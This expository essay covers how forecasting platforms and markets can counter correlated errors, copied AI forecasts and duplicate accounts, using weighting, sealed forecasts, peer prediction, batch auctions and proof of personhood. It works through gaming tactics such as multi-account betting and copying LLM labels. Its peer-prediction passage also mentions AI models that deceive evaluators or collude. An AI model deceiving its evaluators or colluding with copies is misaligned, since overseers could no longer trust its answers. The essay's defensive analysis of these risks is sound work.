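An organizer can measure shared errors on questions that have already resolved. The average correlation between participants' errors gives the effective number of participants. Begin and colleagues recommend that prediction markets monitor this number. As with the correlations between models on Metaculus questions, it means little without the same calculation for people who answered the same questions.

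Even before any questions have resolved, the pattern of votes offers a clue about whether voters share errors. Sasahara and colleagues use the term "dissent deficit" for a panel that splits less often than independent voters would. A panel can also appear to have a deficit because questions differ in difficulty. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time on every question, at least two will dissent on about 61 percent of questions. If they are always right on half the questions and right 80 percent of the time on the rest, they still average 90 percent, but at least two will dissent on only 47 percent. A deficit that remains after adjusting for difficulty is evidence of shared errors.

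The organizer can then give less weight to forecasters who repeat one another. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits the method to Bates and Granger, who proposed it in 1969. It chooses the weights

*w* = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones and Σ is the error covariance matrix, a table with each forecaster's error variance on the diagonal and each pair's covariance elsewhere. If no forecaster is too high or too low on average, these weights give the smallest possible error variance among all weights that add up to 1.

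Suppose three AI forecasts each have an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8. A person's forecast has an error variance of 1.5, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. The average of the AI forecasts has a variance of (1 + 2 × 0.8)/3, or about 0.87, only slightly better than a single AI forecast. The formula weights two unrelated sources in proportion to 1 divided by their variance. The person's forecast therefore gets a weight of (1/1.5)/(1/1.5 + 1/0.87), or about 0.37, and the AI forecasts share the rest.

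| Weights | Person's weight | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecasts only | 0 | 0.87 |
| By accuracy, ignoring correlation | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Inverse covariance | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The person is the least accurate of the four forecasters but gets the largest weight. Weighting by accuracy alone does worse here than weighting everyone equally, because it favors the three forecasters who make the same mistakes.

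The best weights reduce error variance by only 0.03 compared with equal weights, and having to estimate them can easily add more than that. If errors are normally distributed, weights estimated from *n* resolved questions give an expected error variance of 0.55 × (1 + 3/(*n* − 4)), where 3 is the number of weights that can vary freely. With 20 questions this is 0.65, which is worse than equal weights. Estimated weights do better than equal ones only after 56 questions.

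*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that simple averages of forecasts have repeatedly beaten weighted averages that should be better in theory. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) gives Smith and Wallis's explanation that when the best weights are close to equal, the error in estimating them outweighs the benefit of using them. Weights also go out of date. If a developer replaces the model behind a bot, the bot's record on the previous 56 questions may become nearly useless.

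Requiring participants to disclose their models would make the estimates more reliable. If the organizer knows that the three AI forecasts come from one model, it can group them and estimate only the person's weight. The expected variance is then 0.55 × (1 + 1/(*n* − 2)), and 20 questions are enough for the estimated weight to do as well as equal weights. Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms consider such disclosure, but nobody seems to have tested it on a public platform.

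Operators could lie about which model they use, and some would consider that information a trade secret. An organizer could check by running popular models on the same questions and looking for participants whose answers match a model's too closely. Publishing the disclosures would show manipulators which model's errors to exploit, so it may be better to keep them confidential.

An organizer that controls its own panel can choose the models instead. On true-or-false medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues selected models one at a time for the information each would add. Five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3 percent, compared with 17.0 percent for models chosen by accuracy alone. Using all twelve models made the results worse. The rule for combining answers had to learn from past questions what each pattern of answers meant, and it had only about 6,700 examples for the 4,096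 patterns that twelve models can produce.

### Sealed forecasts

When participants copy the crowd instead of reporting what they know, weighting their answers can't recover the missing information. Suppose ten forecasters each have an independent estimate with an error variance of 1. If they all report it, the average has an error variance of 0.1. Now suppose the first forecast is public and the other nine forecasters each report the midpoint between it and their own estimate. The error variance of each of those nine forecasts falls to 0.5, but that of the average more than triples, to 0.325, because every forecast now includes the first forecaster's error.

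Sealed forecasts prevent this by hiding the crowd's figure until each participant has answered. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) tested the idea on Estimize, a website where professional analysts, students and others forecast companies' earnings. For randomly chosen stocks and users, the site hid other people's forecasts until the user had submitted a blind one, then immediately revealed them and allowed revisions. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one.

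A separate comparison matched the blind forecasts with forecasts that other users made at about the same time. The blind forecasts were individually less accurate, but their average was more accurate, as we would expect from the example of the ten forecasters. Estimize switched to blind forecasting in November 2015. According to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the site's average beat the Wall Street consensus 64 percent of the time when users couldn't see one another's estimates, and nearly 57 percent when they could.

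The main drawback of sealed forecasts is that participants can't build on what others have found. A platform could collect a sealed forecast from everyone, reveal the results and then publish a second average that includes revisions. Readers would still have to wait for the first average, which matters when news moves fast. Sealing also doesn't stop copies of one model from giving similar answers, since they do so even without seeing one another's.

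### Paying for improvement on the price

Participants can still copy a price from another website, so a platform may also need to stop rewarding copies. It can pay each forecaster for the improvement in the Brier score over the current price:

(*p* − *o*)² − (*f* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the price, *f* is the forecast and *o* is the outcome, 1 or 0. A forecaster who copies the price earns zero. If the price is 0.40 and a forecaster correctly believes the chance is 70 percent, reporting 0.70 earns an expected (0.70 − 0.40)², or 0.09, which is $9 for the research at $100 per point. The LMSR already rewards traders similarly, but with a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score.

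The rule works only if forecasters can also lose money. Suppose the platform pays for improvements but doesn't collect losses, and the true chance is 40 percent, as the price implies. An operator with no information could open two accounts, forecast 60 percent from one and 20 percent from the other, and abandon whichever loses. The operator would earn $15 on average, more than the honest researcher gets.

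The platform also has to choose which price to compare each forecast with. If a thousand copies of one model all report 70 percent and the platform compares each report with the original price of 40 percent, it pays a thousand times for one piece of information. If it compares each forecast with the previous one, only the first copy earns anything. This costs the platform much less, but it makes forecasters compete to report first.

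Estimize has used a version of this rule. It awards points to forecasts that beat the Wall Street consensus and deducts points from those that do worse, and bolder forecasts gain or lose more. Da and Huang found that Estimize users gave their own information more weight than an ideal forecaster would. This overconfidence can make the average forecast more accurate by counteracting herding, but Da and Huang didn't test whether the points system caused the overconfidence.

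### Questions without a known answer

Some questions, such as whether a past policy caused a recession, are never settled, so the organizer can't pay for accuracy or calculate anyone's errors. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking respondents for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one with more support than people predicted.

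One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outvoted. Suppose 60 of 100 people say yes, but on average people predicted 75 would. "No" then has 40 votes when people expected 25, so the rule correctly selects "no". Across 490 questions on subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote.

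Copies of one AI model can easily make the "surprisingly popular" method pick the wrong answer. If 100 copies join the Philadelphia vote, and all answer yes and predict that 75 percent of participants will too, then 160 of the 200 participants, or 80 percent, say yes. That is more than the predicted 75 percent, so yes, the wrong answer, is surprisingly popular.

The rule also works poorly when all the respondents are AI models. It needs a minority that knows the answer and expects to be outvoted, and Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Consensus is Not Verification* that groups of models rarely contain one. They collected 25 answers per question from each of five openly available models, which were better at predicting one another's answers than at answering correctly. On a small set of very hard questions, the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80 percent of the time.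 On the other sets, the opposite choice did about as well as chance or worse.

In two other tests, the rule was also less accurate than a majority vote. In Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, four models judged 871 items of computer code, and the rule was about one percentage point less accurate. Its stated confidence was better calibrated, however, so it may be useful for deciding which verdicts to check. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) simulated four independent agents of unequal accuracy on two-option questions. A version of the rule that estimated the predictions from past answers was right 79.9 percent of the time, compared with 85.1 percent for the majority. Because these agents were independent, shared errors are not the only reason the rule can fail in small AI panels.

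Peer prediction is a way to pay people for honest work on questions without a known answer. One version bases a participant's pay on how often their answers match a peer's on the same question, minus how often their answer to one question matches the peer's answer to a different one. Someone who always says yes earns nothing, because their answers match the peer's equally often in both cases.

Suppose workers label comments as toxic or harmless, half are toxic, and a careful worker is right 90 percent of the time. Two careful workers give the same label to the same comment 82 percent of the time, and their labels for unrelated comments match 50 percent of the time. Each worker's score is the difference between these rates, 0.32. An LLM is right 70 percent of the time, but two workers who copy the same answers from it always agree, so each scores 0.50. A copier paired with a careful worker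 scores 0.16. Copying therefore scores higher on average than careful work once about a third of the other workers copy.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy for workers who copy an LLM's answers. The platform runs an LLM itself and compares workers only across questions on which that LLM gave the same answer. Among comments that the LLM calls toxic, two copiers always answer "toxic", so they agree as often on different comments as on the same one and score zero. The two careful workers still score about 0.27, because both disagree with the LLM on the same comments.

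In simulations with real workers' labels, this method scored a randomly chosen worker above a randomly chosen cheater 85 percent of the time on one dataset, compared with 70 percent without the LLM adjustment. On toxicity labels, the adjustment raised this only from 89 to 91 percent. The method works best if the platform correctly guesses which model the cheaters use. Even then, two runs of the same model can share variations that the platform's own run doesn't capture.

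Peer prediction can also help evaluate AI models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that its scoring method penalizes a model that deceives alone, but the proof does not cover models that collude. Copies of one model could give the same false answer without planning to.

The same weakness affects attempts to infer accuracy from agreement. Ai and colleagues estimate each model's weight from how often its answers match the others', without knowing any correct answers. This raised the accuracy of a four-model panel from 89.3 to 90.4 percent on a general knowledge test. The calculation assumes that models agree only because they are right, or by chance. If two identical copies are right 60 percent of the time and an independent person is right 80 percent of the time, the copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the person 56 percent of the time. The calculation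 would then put the copies' accuracy at 100 percent and the person's at 56 percent.

### Batch auctions

Races to be first, which a forecasting platform can create by accident, are routine on stock exchanges. Suppose a market maker offers shares at $100.00 when public news raises their value to $100.05. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while other programs try to accept it, and the exchange processes whichever message arrives first. A program that wins by a millionth of a second can buy 1,000 shares and gain $50 without knowing anything the others don't. Market makers cover such losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive for everyone, including traders who do research.

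*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at one price. Programs that saw the news in time would bid against each other until the price reached $100.05, so the fastest would not earn the $50 just by being first. A program that gets news a ten-thousandth of a second before its rivals would benefit only if the news arrived in the last ten-thousandth of a second before the deadline, which would happen one time in a thousand.

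In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues also predicted from theory that batches should attract more waiting orders and so make small flash crashes less likely. Batches wouldn't stop slower copying, in which a program watches an analyst buy for an hour and then buys ahead of the analyst's remaining orders.

Waiting a tenth of a second hardly affects an investor, but much longer batches would make it harder for traders to learn from one another. If traders A, B and C each had a separate clue about the bill and placed their orders in one batch, each would value the contract at $0.70, so that would be the price, even though their clues together justify $0.93. They would need further batches to infer one another's clues from the price. But a long first batch could also protect a prediction market from early herding, much as sealed forecasts do, because traders could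 not yet react to one another's orders.

### Trading halts

Batching orders doesn't create buyers when everybody wants to sell. Exchanges can halt trading after a large fall to give people time to check for news and place new orders. The best-known apparent success is the five-second halt in E-mini futures on May 6, 2010. The price recovered afterward, but this is only one case, and it might have recovered without the halt.

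The prospect of a halt can also cause the selling that halts are meant to prevent. Suppose trading stops for the day if the market falls 7 percent, and it has already fallen 6 percent. A fund that needs cash by evening can't risk waiting, so it sells immediately and pushes the market closer to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compared a model market with and without such a rule. With the rule, the price became much more volatile as it neared the limit, which made a halt more likely. Their data on real trading support the model's predictions.

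China halted trading across its stock market on January 4 and 7, 2016. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed price discovery. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that hit their own daily price ceilings during the market's collapse. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings on prices was six times as strong when the market index came within 3 percent of the level that would halt all trading.

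These findings are mostly about long or market-wide halts, and a brief pause gives investors less reason to rush. But five seconds may be too short for almost any person, or for an LLM agent that takes a minute to reason, so only fast programs could place new orders in that time. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* argues on theoretical grounds that the magnet effect would be weaker if halts were triggered by high volatility rather than by a particular price. A published price limit could be especially risky with AI agents, since thousands of copies could all calculate the same moment to sell before the price reaches it.

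### Proof of personhood, deposits and limits

Duplicate accounts distort votes and medians much more than markets, where influence depends on money. The most direct remedy for a vote is proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. An issuer could check a passport, scan an iris or meet applicants face to face before giving them a credential. Cryptography can let people prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing their name. The website can still tell if someone uses the same credential to open a second account.

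The privacy risk is greatest at the issuer, which may hold the documents or scans. People can't change their irises after a leak, as they could a password. The requirement also excludes people without the right documents, a suitable phone or an office nearby, and those people may know things the remaining voters don't. Some legitimate participants, such as whistleblowers, would stay away if they doubted the promise of anonymity.

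Proof of personhood verifies who holds an account, but the holder can still paste in a chatbot's answer or rent the account out. If accounts rent for $5 each, an operator can get 40 votes for $200, enough to make the other votes in the earlier electorate of 101 people almost irrelevant.

A platform can instead require a deposit, or stake, for each account. A refundable deposit does little by itself, because at 5 percent annual interest, locking up $100 in each of 40 accounts costs less than $17 a month. Deposits work better if participants forfeit them for bad forecasts, which would also stop participants from escaping losses by abandoning the losing account. But honest forecasters can lose money through bad luck, and a $100 deposit deters a student far more than a trading firm.

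Limits per operator are simpler where accounts are already public. For example, Metaculus could give the 62 bots it ran in its spring tournament one combined vote in a pooled forecast. This loses little information if the bots are nearly identical, but more if one operator has built several that really differ. A limit per operator also fails if 62 separate operators use the same model and prompt, so a platform needs to know which model each bot uses as well as who owns it.

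### Whether to exclude AI agents

A platform could avoid much of this work by admitting only people. Whether that improves accuracy depends on what it would otherwise do with the AI forecasts. Suppose 100 people submit forecasts with an error variance of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.1 between any two people's errors. AI agents submit another 300 forecasts, with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between any two agents' errors. The people's errors are uncorrelated with the agents' errors.

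| Rule | Error variance of the pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| People only | 0.16 |
| Everyone, equal weights | 0.46 |
| Everyone, with 17% of the total weight on AI agents | 0.14 |

When agents outnumber people, excluding the agents is far better than weighting every participant equally, even though each agent is more accurate than each person. But excluding them is slightly worse than giving the agents as a group a suitable weight. The advantage of keeping them would be smaller if people and agents shared errors, and much larger on questions that attract only a handful of people.

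Even an unweighted pool of people and agents would beat people alone if each agent's error variance fell below about 0.34, less than a quarter of a person's. The leading bots on Metaculus are now about as accurate as professional forecasters when pooled, so banning bots there could remove some of the best forecasts along with many weak ones. A platform could instead admit agents once they have a record of accurate forecasts on resolved questions, though new agents would have to wait while they built one.

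Prices became less informative after high-frequency trading began, which offers some support for restricting fast trading programs. But it is weak evidence for banning LLM agents, because they can do research that the older programs could not. Removing all automated traders would also remove most of the standing offers that let people trade immediately.

A ban is also hard to enforce. If 40 of the 100 people in the example submit an AI model's forecast as their own, the pooled forecast has an error variance of 0.19. If those 40 disclosed this, the platform could reduce the variance to 0.14 by giving their forecasts less weight, but a ban gives them a reason to hide it.
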